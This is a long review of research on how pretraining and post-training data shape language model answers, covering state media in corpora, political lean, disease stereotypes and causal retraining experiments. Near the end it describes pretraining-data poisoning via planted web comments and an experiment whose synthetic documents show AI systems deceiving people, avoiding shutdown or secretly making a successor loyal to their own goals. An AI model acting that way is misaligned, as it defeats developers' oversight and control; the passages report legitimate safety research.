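Li and colleagues searched FineWeb and FineWeb2 for the websites of outlets listed in State Media Monitor, a database of state and public media. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, has 118 million articles (58 million without repeats) from 136 countries in 114 languages. It includes editorially independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and outlets where a government controls the editorial line.

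In English, controlled and independent state media together make up 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the pages in each snapshot. The controlled outlets' share of those state media pages grew from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The number of controlled pages more than doubled in 2016. The number of independent pages fell sharply in 2024, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers beginning to block web crawlers. An outlet that wants to spread its message has less reason to block them. The researchers applied the 2025 labels to every year, so Voice of America, which the database reclassified as controlled in 2025, counts as controlled throughout. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises from 33 to 82 percent.

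State media take up a much larger share of the text in some other languages.

| Language | Pages in FineWeb2 | Share from state media | Part of that share from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Māori | 167,000 | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
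| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

State media can dominate a small language more easily because there is little other text in it. Their 17.8 percent share of the Uyghur text comes to about 30,000 pages, which one busy newsroom could publish in a few years. Russian state media have about 7 million pages in the corpus but make up only 1 percent of the Russian text. They would need about 150 million pages to reach the Uyghur share. Small languages also attract fewer commercial publishers because they have fewer readers, and many of their speakers write in a larger language online. A state can pay for a newsroom that the market would not support, and its articles are usually free to read.

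A high share of state media text does not necessarily indicate propaganda. In Māori and Nynorsk, all of this text comes from independent broadcasters, and removing it would reduce the amount of good writing available for training. In Uyghur, it comes only from controlled or unlabeled outlets. But even fair-minded newsrooms have their own subjects and habits, so a model that learns a language largely from news may handle its words for ministers and elections better than its words for cooking.

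Where governments disagree, text can be lopsided in both amount and framing. Li and colleagues extracted facts from about 216,000 English articles by state-controlled Russian outlets and about 4,000 by state-controlled Ukrainian ones. The two sides' article counts are much closer in Russian and Ukrainian, so the imbalance is greatest in English, the language that most foreign readers and most language models use. The Russian outlets describe Crimea as having "rejoined Russia", while the Ukrainian outlets say that Russia annexed it. Waight and colleagues (2026) also found Chinese state-coordinated text in another corpus, CulturaX.

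Li and colleagues also tested what happens when a model retrieves such articles. They asked four older models, including GPT-4o, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, using the languages of the countries that claim it. When the models could retrieve only state media from the country whose language the question used, their answers differed more across languages, most of all when the articles were in English. Pooling state media from all the claimants made the answers more consistent but moved them further from Wikipedia's account. These results show that models can follow slanted documents they retrieve, but not how much the same documents affect a model trained on them among billions of others.

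### What survives crawling and curation

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces HalfLife, a method for estimating how often text that outsiders add to web pages reaches a training corpus. HalfLife multiplies the probabilities that a page accepts outside text, that the crawler and text extractor keep it, and that the developer's filters let the page through. For public comments, the estimate is a small fraction of 1 percent of pages, because few pages have comments and the filters reject most of those that do.

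Graf and colleagues calculate that planted comments, though a small fraction of the corpus, would exceed Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, the latest version of the Dolma corpus. Unsurprisingly, the filters removed planted comments about as often as real ones, since they select text by how it reads and not by why someone wrote it. Automated advertisements do not get through because their content is missing from the plain text that the crawler saves. The researchers ran a simulation and posted nothing on real sites, so their estimate depends on how well the simulation matches the pipelines that companies use.

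Some developers therefore also filter by subject. Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, built TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team first removed websites blacklisted as propaganda outlets but still found anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material in the Russian text. They then sorted the remaining Russian documents into 200 clusters by the words they contained and deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

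This approach catches propaganda wherever it appears, including copies on sites that no blacklist covers, and the team didn't have to judge millions of documents one by one. But a document's subject does not reveal its position. A cluster about war can contain an invented atrocity story, a Russian exile's reporting and a Ukrainian's diary in Russian, and the filter deletes all three. A history cluster may include accounts of Stalin's purges, and an LGBT cluster may include advice for gay teenagers in Russia. The model can still learn about these subjects from its other languages, but its answers in Russian may then rely on what Latvians, Germans and Americans have written. Whether that makes the answers better probably depends on how much of the deleted text was propaganda. Bergmanis and colleagues don't measure this or compare models trained with and without the filter. A narrower filter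 could have used subject to find suspicious documents and then judged what each one claimed, though this would have taken more work.

Developers also change the proportions of what remains, so models that draw on similar web text can learn from very different mixtures. The team behind Apertus, an open multilingual model, kept only the best-scoring 10 or 33 percent of documents in each of 20 languages with plenty of text, and sampled documents in the other languages at random, according to *Apertus* (2025). For TildeOpen, Tilde repeated text in smaller languages up to 2.5 times, and English made up about a fifth of the training text. Bergmanis and colleagues put the English share of training text for EuroLLM, another European model, at roughly half.

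A skew in the training text does not prove a skew in the answers, partly because post-training and retrieval can change them later. The effect may also depend on the question. News stories may mention terrorism far more often than heart disease, but a model also trained on official mortality tables can correctly name heart disease when someone asks what kills the most Americans. The news could have more influence when someone asks what dangers to worry about, because the tables don't directly answer that question. Testing this would require comparing the text with the model's answers to both questions.

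## Training text compared with model answers

Testing whether a model's answers follow its training text requires access to both, so most of these studies use open models with published corpora. The Allen Institute for AI trained its OLMo models on successive versions of Dolma, EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on the Pile, and the Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 2 largely on RefinedWeb. With access to both the model and its corpus, a researcher can count how often each of hundreds of things appears in the text, ask the model about each one, and check whether the counts correlate with the answers.

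Trillions of tokens are too many to read through for each count, so researchers first build an index that returns how often any string of words occurs. But strings don't correspond exactly to entities (particular people, places or things). "Georgia" can be a country or an American state, while "the U.S." and "America" usually mean the same country. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts all mentions of an entity and also counts each of its names separately. *LMEnt* (2025) links 400 million mentions to 7.3 million entities, including phrases that refer back to a name without repeating it. Its corpus has 3.6 billion tokens, while the largest study of exposure had to search about two thousand times as many.

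### Exposure and judgments of popularity

In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens of the OLMo 3 pretraining corpus. From Wikidata, a public database of facts, they randomly drew 5,000 entities of each of five types (people, locations, organizations, works of art and products). They used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States, then counted how often each entity's name and remaining aliases appeared in the corpus. For each type, they kept the 200 entities with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most, for a total of 2,000.

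They then asked two OLMo chatbots, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, how popular these entities were, using two methods. In the first, the researchers asked for a score from 0 to 1,000 three times per entity and took the average. In the second, they showed the model two entities at a time, asked three times which was more popular, and took the majority choice. They turned those choices into a ranking with a standard formula for ranking competitors from match results. As an outside measure of popularity, they used views of each entity's Wikipedia page from July 2015 to December 2024.

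The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with exposure, averaged over the five types. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when their orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Measure compared with exposure | All entities | 200 rarest of each type | 200 most common of each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pageviews | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
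| 7B model, scores | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| 7B model, pairwise choices | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| 32B model, scores | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| 32B model, pairwise choices | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

The correlations in the first column are high partly because of how the researchers chose the entities. A measure that ranked every common entity above every rare one, but ordered the entities within each group at random, would have an expected correlation with exposure of 0.75. So the 32B model's 0.795 mostly reflects an ability to tell common entities from rare ones, which is the easiest part of the task. Mozafari and colleagues limited themselves to 400 entities per type because comparing all 5,000 in pairs would have taken about 750 million prompts. Choosing the 400 at random would have required no more prompts and would have included entities between the common and rare groups.

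The other two columns have the opposite problem. Among the rarest entities, the counts may differ by only a few mentions, so even a model that depended heavily on exposure could have a low correlation. The correlation for a random sample probably lies between 0.3 and 0.8.

The paper also concludes that the models' judgments agree more closely with exposure than with Wikipedia popularity. Its main table can't support this, because every figure in it measures agreement with exposure, and the researchers don't report how well the models agree with Wikipedia pageviews. They show only that exposure correlates more strongly with the 32B model's ranking (0.795) than with the pageviews (0.755). Given those two figures, the correlation between the model's ranking and the pageviews could be anything from about 0.2 to almost 1, so it could be higher than 0.795. The researchers have released their data,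 so someone could calculate the missing figure.

Shared names could also favor exposure over pageviews. The exposure count and the question to the model both use an entity's name, while pageviews are counted for a single page. An obscure person with a celebrity's name would get a high count, perhaps a high rating from the model, and few pageviews. The GPT-4.1 check removed ambiguous aliases but apparently not ambiguous main names.

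The results still fit the idea that exposure shapes what a model rates as popular. Within both the rare and the common group, the 32B model's pairwise choices track exposure more closely than pageviews do. But a model has popularity bias only if it favors the famous option when the question is about something other than fame, so identifying what is famous is not enough to show it.

### When frequency is a clue to the truth

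How much people write about something is often related to its real properties. Large countries, for example, have more people, trade and wars than small ones, so people write about them more. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.62 between area and number of mentions in the OLMo 2 corpus for 215 countries and territories, with both measured on logarithmic scales. A model that always called the more frequently mentioned country larger would therefore be right fairly often without knowing any areas. A correlation between a model's answers and the mention counts could come from this shortcut or from knowledge of the countries' areas, since larger countries tend to be mentioned more.

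Researchers can test whether a model's answers follow frequency in the training text or the truth by asking questions on which the two disagree. For example, France appears about 211 million times in the corpus and Brazil about 67 million times, but Brazil is some fifteen times larger in area.

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models to compare pairs of entities on ten attributes, such as river length and stadium capacity, and separately asked for the numerical values. The models often chose the wrong entity even when their own numbers gave the right answer. The researchers then selected questions so that the more popular entity was correct half the time. They balanced three other features in the same way: which entity came first in the question, which was more closely associated with words such as "longest", and whether the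 model's own numbers gave the right answer. All 16 combinations appeared equally often, so none of the four features was correlated with another.

Both small and large models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as accurate when the more popular entity was the right answer. The order of the entities had a larger effect, nearly doubling the smallest Qwen model's accuracy when the right answer was in the position it favored. Asking the models to reason in writing before choosing made them use their numbers more consistently. Lehmann and colleagues measured popularity by Wikipedia pageviews, so their test can separate an entity's fame from whether it is the right answer, but can't show whether the effect comes from the entity's exposure in the corpus or its fame in the world.

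Chan and colleagues used mention counts from the corpus itself and followed the OLMo 2 models through training. They asked the models to make nine kinds of comparison, each in both directions, such as which country is larger and which is smaller. In the earliest saved version of the 32B model, mention counts explained the choices better than either the order of the entities or their true values in 15 of the 18 tasks. These included eight of the nine tasks that asked for the smaller entity. The more frequently mentioned entity is usually the wrong answer in those tasks, so partial knowledge of the facts is unlikely to explain the result. On country area, the 32B model began to follow the true values after about 400 billion tokens and the 13B model after about a trillion. The 1B and 7B models never did, and mostly chose by position. Small models that the researchers trained on text with more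 even counts relied less on frequency, which suggests that uneven counts cause this reliance.

So when the training text contains the right answer, a large enough model can mostly rely on knowledge rather than on how often something appears in the text. This is less encouraging for underspecified questions, because a model can learn the area of Brazil from its training text but not which country the next user lives in.

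### Political text and political answers

Political opinions can't be checked against a correct answer, so researchers compare a model's answers with the opinions in its training text. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six training datasets. Two language models classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral group included everything without an evident lean, such as recipes and programming questions.

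| Training data | Model and stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example conversations | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
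| Preferred and rejected answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Many documents on both sides discuss the federal government, climate protection and relations with China. Left-leaning documents also focus on the rights of racial and sexual minorities, gender equality, renewable energy, affordable housing and farming in California. Right-leaning documents focus on markets, taxation, net neutrality, Christianity, gun laws, policing and abortion law. This difference in topics could matter as much as the totals, because a model might learn about housing mainly from left-leaning writers and about gun laws mainly from right-leaning ones. Its slant would then vary with the subject of the question.

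The ratios are rough. In a test on news articles that people had labeled, the classifier found 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, so the real imbalance could be larger. It could also be smaller, because the classifier may have mistaken some neutral documents for left-leaning ones. About 94 percent of Dolma 3 is neutral, so mistaking just 1 percent of those documents would account for about a quarter of the left-leaning total.

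Ceron and colleagues also checked the web addresses of documents against a list of 94 popular American news outlets. In the three corpora with usable addresses, 80 to 86 percent of the matching documents came from left-leaning outlets, but 74 of the 94 outlets (79 percent) count as left-leaning. The corpora therefore seem to roughly reproduce an imbalance among the most visited news sites, with little sign that the developers' filters added much to it.

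"Left" also has an American meaning here, since the classifier's instructions mention Democratic and Republican viewpoints and phrases such as "death tax". A document defending public health insurance could count as left-leaning even though all major parties in Germany share that view. The ratios don't compare the corpora with public opinion in any country, so they cannot show whether the text is further left than the models' future users.

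To compare text with answers, the researchers turned to eight policy issues, such as expanded social welfare and restrictive migration policy. They took 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, including one that childcare should be free for all parents at least three days a week. Each model responded to each statement 2,160 times, in varied wordings. The average gave a stance on each issue from −1 (consistent opposition) to 1 (consistent support). For the corpora, GPT-5.4 mini judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy, and the stance was

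(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents).

In the RefinedWeb sample, for example, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives 0.59.

Across the eight issues, the average correlation between a model's stances and those in its training data was 0.88. The OLMo base model had correlations of 0.92 and 0.91 with its two pretraining corpora, and the later OLMo versions had correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 with their post-training data. Falcon's correlation was 0.88. Pythia's was only 0.66, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93, and many of its answers were invalid. Five of the seven pairs of model and training data involve OLMo, so the average depends heavily on one family of models.

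A correlation of 0.88 mainly shows that models and corpora lean the same way, rather than that the models picked up the strength of opinion in the text on each issue. Four of the issues are named after left-leaning policies and four after right-leaning ones, so a left-leaning model or corpus will tend to score above zero on the first four and below zero on the others. Based on the document counts that Ceron and colleagues publish, a hypothetical model that took the left-leaning side equally firmly on all eight issues would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb, slightly higher than Falcon's. Scoring every issue on the same right-to-left scale before calculating the correlation would test whether a stronger lean in the text goes with a stronger lean in the answers. There is already some sign that it does, because law and order has one of the weakest stances in most of the corpora and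 in most of the models.

The corpora are also too similar to show whether a model follows its own. Their stances correlate at 0.96 on average, even though the researchers deliberately chose models whose training data did not overlap. Falcon, for example, would probably match Dolma almost as well as its own corpus, RefinedWeb. Language models also judged the documents, so any slant they share with the models under study could raise the agreement.

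The OLMo base model already leaned in the same direction as the later versions, though more weakly, which is evidence against the explanation that chatbots lean left only because of post-training. That explanation was plausible because the raters and writers who shape post-training might share the politics of people who write online, so the answers could match the corpus without having come from it. The example conversations used in post-training pushed further the same way, taking significantly stronger stances than the pretraining corpora on five of the eight issues. Ceron and colleagues could follow all these stages only for OLMo, and they present the link between the text and the answers as an association, without claiming that changing the text would change the answers.

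### The Supreme Court study

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) covers more questions and also compares model answers with public opinion. It uses 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. An existing survey had asked between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans about each case. When asked whether states could ban large religious gatherings during the pandemic, 53.6 percent sided with the Court against the ban, including 77.4 percent of Republicans and 29 percent of Democrats.

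The researchers gave eight models the same choices, 30 times per case. They then searched five corpora for documents with keywords from each case. For a case on lethal injection, they found 206 documents in Dolma. Llama 3 70B rated each document's support for the Court's decision from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the average rating as the corpus's position on the case.

Two OLMo chatbots were the only models trained on exactly the corpus used in the comparison, Dolma. Their answers correlated with it at 0.57 and 0.63, but not significantly with the answers of the public as a whole, Democrats or Republicans. Using a test that allows for the overlap between such correlations, Xu and colleagues confirmed that the OLMo models and GPT-4o were closer to Dolma and two other corpora than to the survey respondents.

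OLMo's answers matched Dolma but did not match those of Democrats. If a general lean to the left explained the match with Dolma, OLMo's answers should have matched both. The match therefore seems to depend on the particular cases, which makes the study more informative than its lower correlations suggest.

Three models were exceptions. Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama and 0.48 with Democratic respondents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the public as a whole, but the test could not show that it was closer to the public than to its own corpus. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, matched none of its listed corpora, perhaps because its answers came partly from text in languages the researchers did not examine.

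GPT-4o and Google's Gemma correlated with Dolma, although their makers have not disclosed what they were trained on. A correlation with one corpus is therefore better evidence that a model reflects web text in general than that it reflects that corpus. The choice of judge is another weakness, because Llama 3 70B rated the documents and was also one of the eight models. If it read ambiguous documents the way other models would, their answers would agree with its ratings more than they should. Xu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between its ratings and human ones on 80 documents, so this kind of error is possible.

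Corpus studies also disagree about which subjects are slanted. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 topics in C4 and found strong progressive leanings on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion but a fairly even balance on economic topics. In Ceron and colleagues' RefinedWeb sample, nearly three times as many documents opposed free-market policy as supported it (1,153 to 397). The two studies use different corpora, topics and classifiers, so it is hard to say which describes web text better.

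### Diseases in text, in people and in answers

Studies of medicine can avoid the shared-cause problem because health statistics provide a standard outside the text. If the text and the statistics disagree about who gets a disease, a model's answers can show which they follow. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, tested this on older models whose exact training text was known. They counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared in the Pile near words for six racial and ethnic groups and three genders. They then measured the probability that Pythia and Mamba models, both trained on the Pile, assigned to sentences of the form "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America". They had official American prevalence figures for 15 of the diseases.

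White people were the most frequently mentioned racial group in the Pile for 87 of the 89 diseases, while Indigenous people often ranked first in the official figures. The models' rankings of the groups had almost no correlation with the official ones, for race or for gender. They usually matched the Pile better, especially on gender, but still not closely. The models' top-ranked racial group often differed from the Pile's, and larger models followed the Pile's gender pattern less closely than smaller ones. Indigenous people ranked second from last in the Pile for 86 diseases, while the models almost always put Hispanic people in that position.

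Part of the mismatch on race comes from using official rates as the standard, meaning the number of cases per 10,000 members of each group. A sentence about who patients "usually" are concerns each group's share of the patients instead. Indigenous people are under 1 percent of the American population, so a disease could be several times as common among them as among white people and most of its patients would still be white. A model that ranked white people first would then be right about the sentence but wrong by the study's measure. This problem doesn't arise for gender, since there are about as many men as women. With only two genders in the official figures, a correlation near zero means the models picked the right one about as often as the wrong one.

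Chen and colleagues also tested larger models from several companies, including Llama 3 and Mistral, and found that none matched the prevalence figures well. The post-training methods they compared did not improve the match. Llama 2 and Mistral models tended to favor Black patients when questioned in English and Spanish but white patients in Chinese and French. The researchers had no good explanation, though they suspected that the mix of pretraining text mattered more than post-training.

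*Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024), a companion study by several of the same researchers, counted mentions of 18 diseases in an early version of RedPajama. Only about 8 percent of the mentions had a word for race within a 100-word window. Of these race terms, 46 percent referred to Black people, who make up 12 percent of the American population, and 38 percent referred to white people, who make up 58 percent. The likely reason is again reporting bias, since writers seldom mention that a patient is white.

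Oddly, white people had the highest count in one corpus and Black people in the other. Differences in the text may explain some of this, but so may the method. Both teams searched for keywords that are also color words. Chen and colleagues gave up on software that would have separated "white" as a race from "white blood cells" because it was too slow. In a corpus with many biomedical papers, such as the Pile, including such phrases could greatly inflate the count for white people.

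Hansen and colleagues compared their counts of words that appear together in RedPajama with patient cases that GPT-4 had written for an earlier study, and called the results mixed. The text slightly overrepresented Black patients with hypertension and Asian patients with hepatitis B, and GPT-4's cases overrepresented them far more. But GPT-4 also wrote too many cases of Hispanic patients with tuberculosis, although the text mentioned them too rarely. The researchers suggest that a model may link two things through a third, such as race to illness through poverty, which their counts would miss. Another possible reason is that GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published, differs from RedPajama.

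Several newer medical studies compare model answers with real-world figures but not with the training text. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) found that models almost always made psychiatric patients female, across prompts and repeated attempts. Depression and anxiety are more common in women, but only by about 1.5 or 2 to 1. The paper attributes the excess to stereotypes in the training text. That may be right, but sharpening could also produce this result even if the proportions in the text were accurate. Counting the male and female psychiatric patients in the training text would help decide between the two explanations.

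The direction of the error also varies between models and diseases. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a test of three Chinese models, Baidu's Ernie made 79 percent of its hypertension patients male, against 42 percent in national data. The three models also wrote too many cases about patients who were Han Chinese, highly educated or well paid. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a review of teaching cases written by models, describes an attempt to correct such errors by having a model help write its own prompt. The mix of patients changed but came no closer to the real one.

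*Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) counts claims about treatments and causes in training text. In Dolma, an estimated 46,000 documents support a link between vaccines and autism, 31 percent of those the study counted on the subject. The share is 61 percent for the claim that fluoride causes cancer and 52 percent for the claim that Gerson therapy, a diet-based treatment, is a remedy for cancer. Doctors and researchers have little reason to write about a treatment they consider worthless, so its promoters can supply most of the text. If a model reproduced these proportions, it would repeat the fluoride claim more often than it rejected it. But a percentage for the whole corpus doesn't show how a model's answer changes with the wording of the question, for example when the question uses the vocabulary of Gerson therapy's promoters.

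## Experiments that change the training text

A match between a corpus and a model's answers does not prove that the text caused the answers. To find out, researchers have to change the text, keep everything else the same and see whether the answers change. Ideally, they would train two models from scratch with the same design, amount of text and post-training, so that the models differed only in one portion of their training text. They would also repeat each run several times, because two runs on identical text can produce slightly different models.

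Few researchers can afford to train a model from scratch on altered text. Even a small model of 6.9 billion parameters takes about 20,000 hours to train on a high-end chip. A cheaper method is to continue pretraining an existing base model on extra text. Extra training can change a model whatever the text, so researchers also need to train a second copy on the same amount of different text for comparison.

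In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng and colleagues continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on news articles or Reddit posts from the left, center or right of American politics. They then tested the models on the Political Compass, a questionnaire with an economic and a social scale. The models mostly moved towards the politics of the added text, but usually not far. The added text also affected a task that did not ask for opinions. When the researchers trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, the left-leaning ones were better at spotting attacks on Black and gay people, and the right-leaning ones were better at spotting attacks on white people and men. Neither model was a chatbot, so the study could not show whether a slant survives post-training.

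### Chinese state media, from corpus to chatbot

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected from web pages to commercial chatbots. They used 530,694 newspaper articles that, by their estimate, the central government had ordered, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

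They first looked for this text in CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl. They compared five-word sequences and found that 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of the corpus, overlapped substantially with the state articles. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, because official phrases and passages spread widely across the Chinese internet. This spread probably explains why the overall share is much higher than the 0.2 percent of Chinese text that Li and colleagues traced to state media's own websites in FineWeb2.

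Waight and colleagues also report that the matching documents outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. For this comparison, they counted state text wherever it appeared but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for both in the same way, the ratio was about 12 to 1.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their corpora, so the researchers next tested whether five of the companies' models had memorized state phrases. They chose the 1,000 sequences of 20 words that best distinguished the state articles from other Chinese web text, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether its continuation closely matched the rest. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from other web pages. The state phrases were also harder to predict, since only 6 percent of their openings had a single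 continuation in the corpus, compared with 44 percent for the other phrases. The models had therefore probably seen the state phrases many times in training, though the test can't show whether this affected the models' opinions.

Waight and colleagues ran the pretraining experiment on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta whose original corpus contained very little Chinese. They trained one copy further on scripted news, a second on other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched by topic, year and length, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text of similar length. They saved each copy after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and gave every saved version the same short post-training in English. They then asked 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favorable to China than the answer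 from a Llama 2 model with the same post-training but no extra pretraining.

After the model was trained on 6,400 scripted documents, its new answer was more favorable almost 80 percent of the time. All three kinds of text made the answers more favorable, so some of this increase came from training on Chinese text in general. The effect of the scripting is the smaller difference between the copy trained on scripted news and the copy trained on other state-controlled news. The 80 percent figure measures how often the answers became more favorable, not by how much.

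Some answers changed a great deal. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on ordinary web text both answered yes. The copy trained on unscripted state news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the answer from the copy trained on scripted news was that China is a democracy. But when asked whether China's local elections are fair and just, the copy trained on ordinary web text gave an answer about as positive as the one from the copy trained on scripted news.

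The scripted news also affected answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and Korean, which share fewer tokens with the articles' simplified Chinese. It was weaker in English. Answers about other countries changed much less. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same general pattern. The effect shrank when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, so post-training in the user's language may counteract part of a slant.

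The experiment is good evidence that state-scripted text can cause a slant, but it gave the text unusual influence. Llama 2's training data included little other Chinese text to balance it, and the scripted news came last in training. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article on the political science website Good Authority, advises caution because recently added documents tend to influence a model more.

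### From the experiment to commercial models

If commercial models learned from similar text, they should favor the Chinese government more when users write in Chinese. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language. Nine research assistants chose the more favorable answer in each pair without knowing which language it came from. On questions about China, they chose the answer originally given in Chinese 75.3 percent of the time, compared with 52.8 percent on other questions. Language models also judged answers to a larger set of questions. On those about China, they chose the answer originally given in Chinese between 68.8 percent (Claude Sonnet) and 88.2 percent (Claude Opus) of the time.

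In an example from ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that it depends on how one defines democracy. The researchers then repeated the audit with questions about Xi or the Communist Party that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, and got similar results.

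Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of their national language's speakers. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in that language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more favorable the answers in its own language tended to be compared with those in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favorable, or those in the national language were slightly less favorable. Questions about the United States and China did not produce the same pattern, so the models were not simply more positive in some languages.

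Of the six studies, only the pretraining experiment tests cause and effect. The search of CulturaX and the memorization test show that state text reached an open corpus and probably commercial ones. In the two audits and the 37-country comparison, answers correlate with language or press freedom, but this could have causes other than state text. Chinese speakers might write more favorably about China even without state control, and developers might post-train their models differently in different languages. In countries with little press freedom, critics may also stay silent or publish abroad. Media control would still cause the resulting slant, but through missing text, which the pretraining experiment didn't test because it only added text.

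Company policy may also play a part. ABC News describes a test in which Meta's Oversight Board asked ten models, in English, to write critical pamphlets, limericks about leaders and similar material. The models were much more likely to comply when the target was a government that permits criticism, such as Japan's, than when it was one that punishes criticism, such as Saudi Arabia's. The board could not determine why, but suggested that biases in the training text and the companies' assessment of their own legal risks might both contribute.

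Waight and colleagues have since repeated the memorization test, the audit with their own questions and the 37-country comparison on newer models. *Model Audit*, on the study's companion website, reports that every commercial model tested, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, was more favorable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit*, on the same site, again links lower press freedom to more favorable answers in the national language. Both analyses leave out questions that a model refused to answer in either language, although the original studies included refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about 24 percent of the questions in *Model Audit*, so the results may not represent its responses to the full set.

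DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, had a fairly small gap on China, with the Chinese-language answer winning 59 percent of comparisons. Its English answers were already strongly favorable to the Chinese government, which left less room for a difference. A model can therefore appear neutral in this kind of audit if its answers are equally slanted in both languages. The replications don't include the pretraining experiment, so its causal evidence still comes only from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1.

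A smaller study by Waight and colleagues covered vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries. They found signs that public health communication also influences models, and that it matters whether a language is spoken mainly in one country. This could help with underspecified questions, because a question in Icelandic, unlike one in English, gives a strong clue about which country's rules the user needs.

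### When text about AI shapes an AI's behavior

Web text includes a lot of writing about AI, from science fiction to research on how AI systems might deceive their developers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text affects what a model does when a prompt tells it that it is an AI assistant. Their experiment came closer to the ideal than the Llama 2 experiment because they varied the text throughout pretraining. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens.

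One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used word lists to remove documents about AI and about hostile nonhuman characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, and repeated other documents to replace them. This filter affected about 9 percent of the documents. The other two models learned from ordinary web text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, written by language models about AI systems in high-stakes situations. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems choosing aligned actions, meaning those their developers intended, while the other's showed them choosing misaligned actions, such as deceiving people, gaining power or avoiding shutdown.

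The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either give the successor the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios, and each set averaged about 2,800 documents per scenario. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

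| Text about AI in the corpus | Scenarios that the synthetic documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

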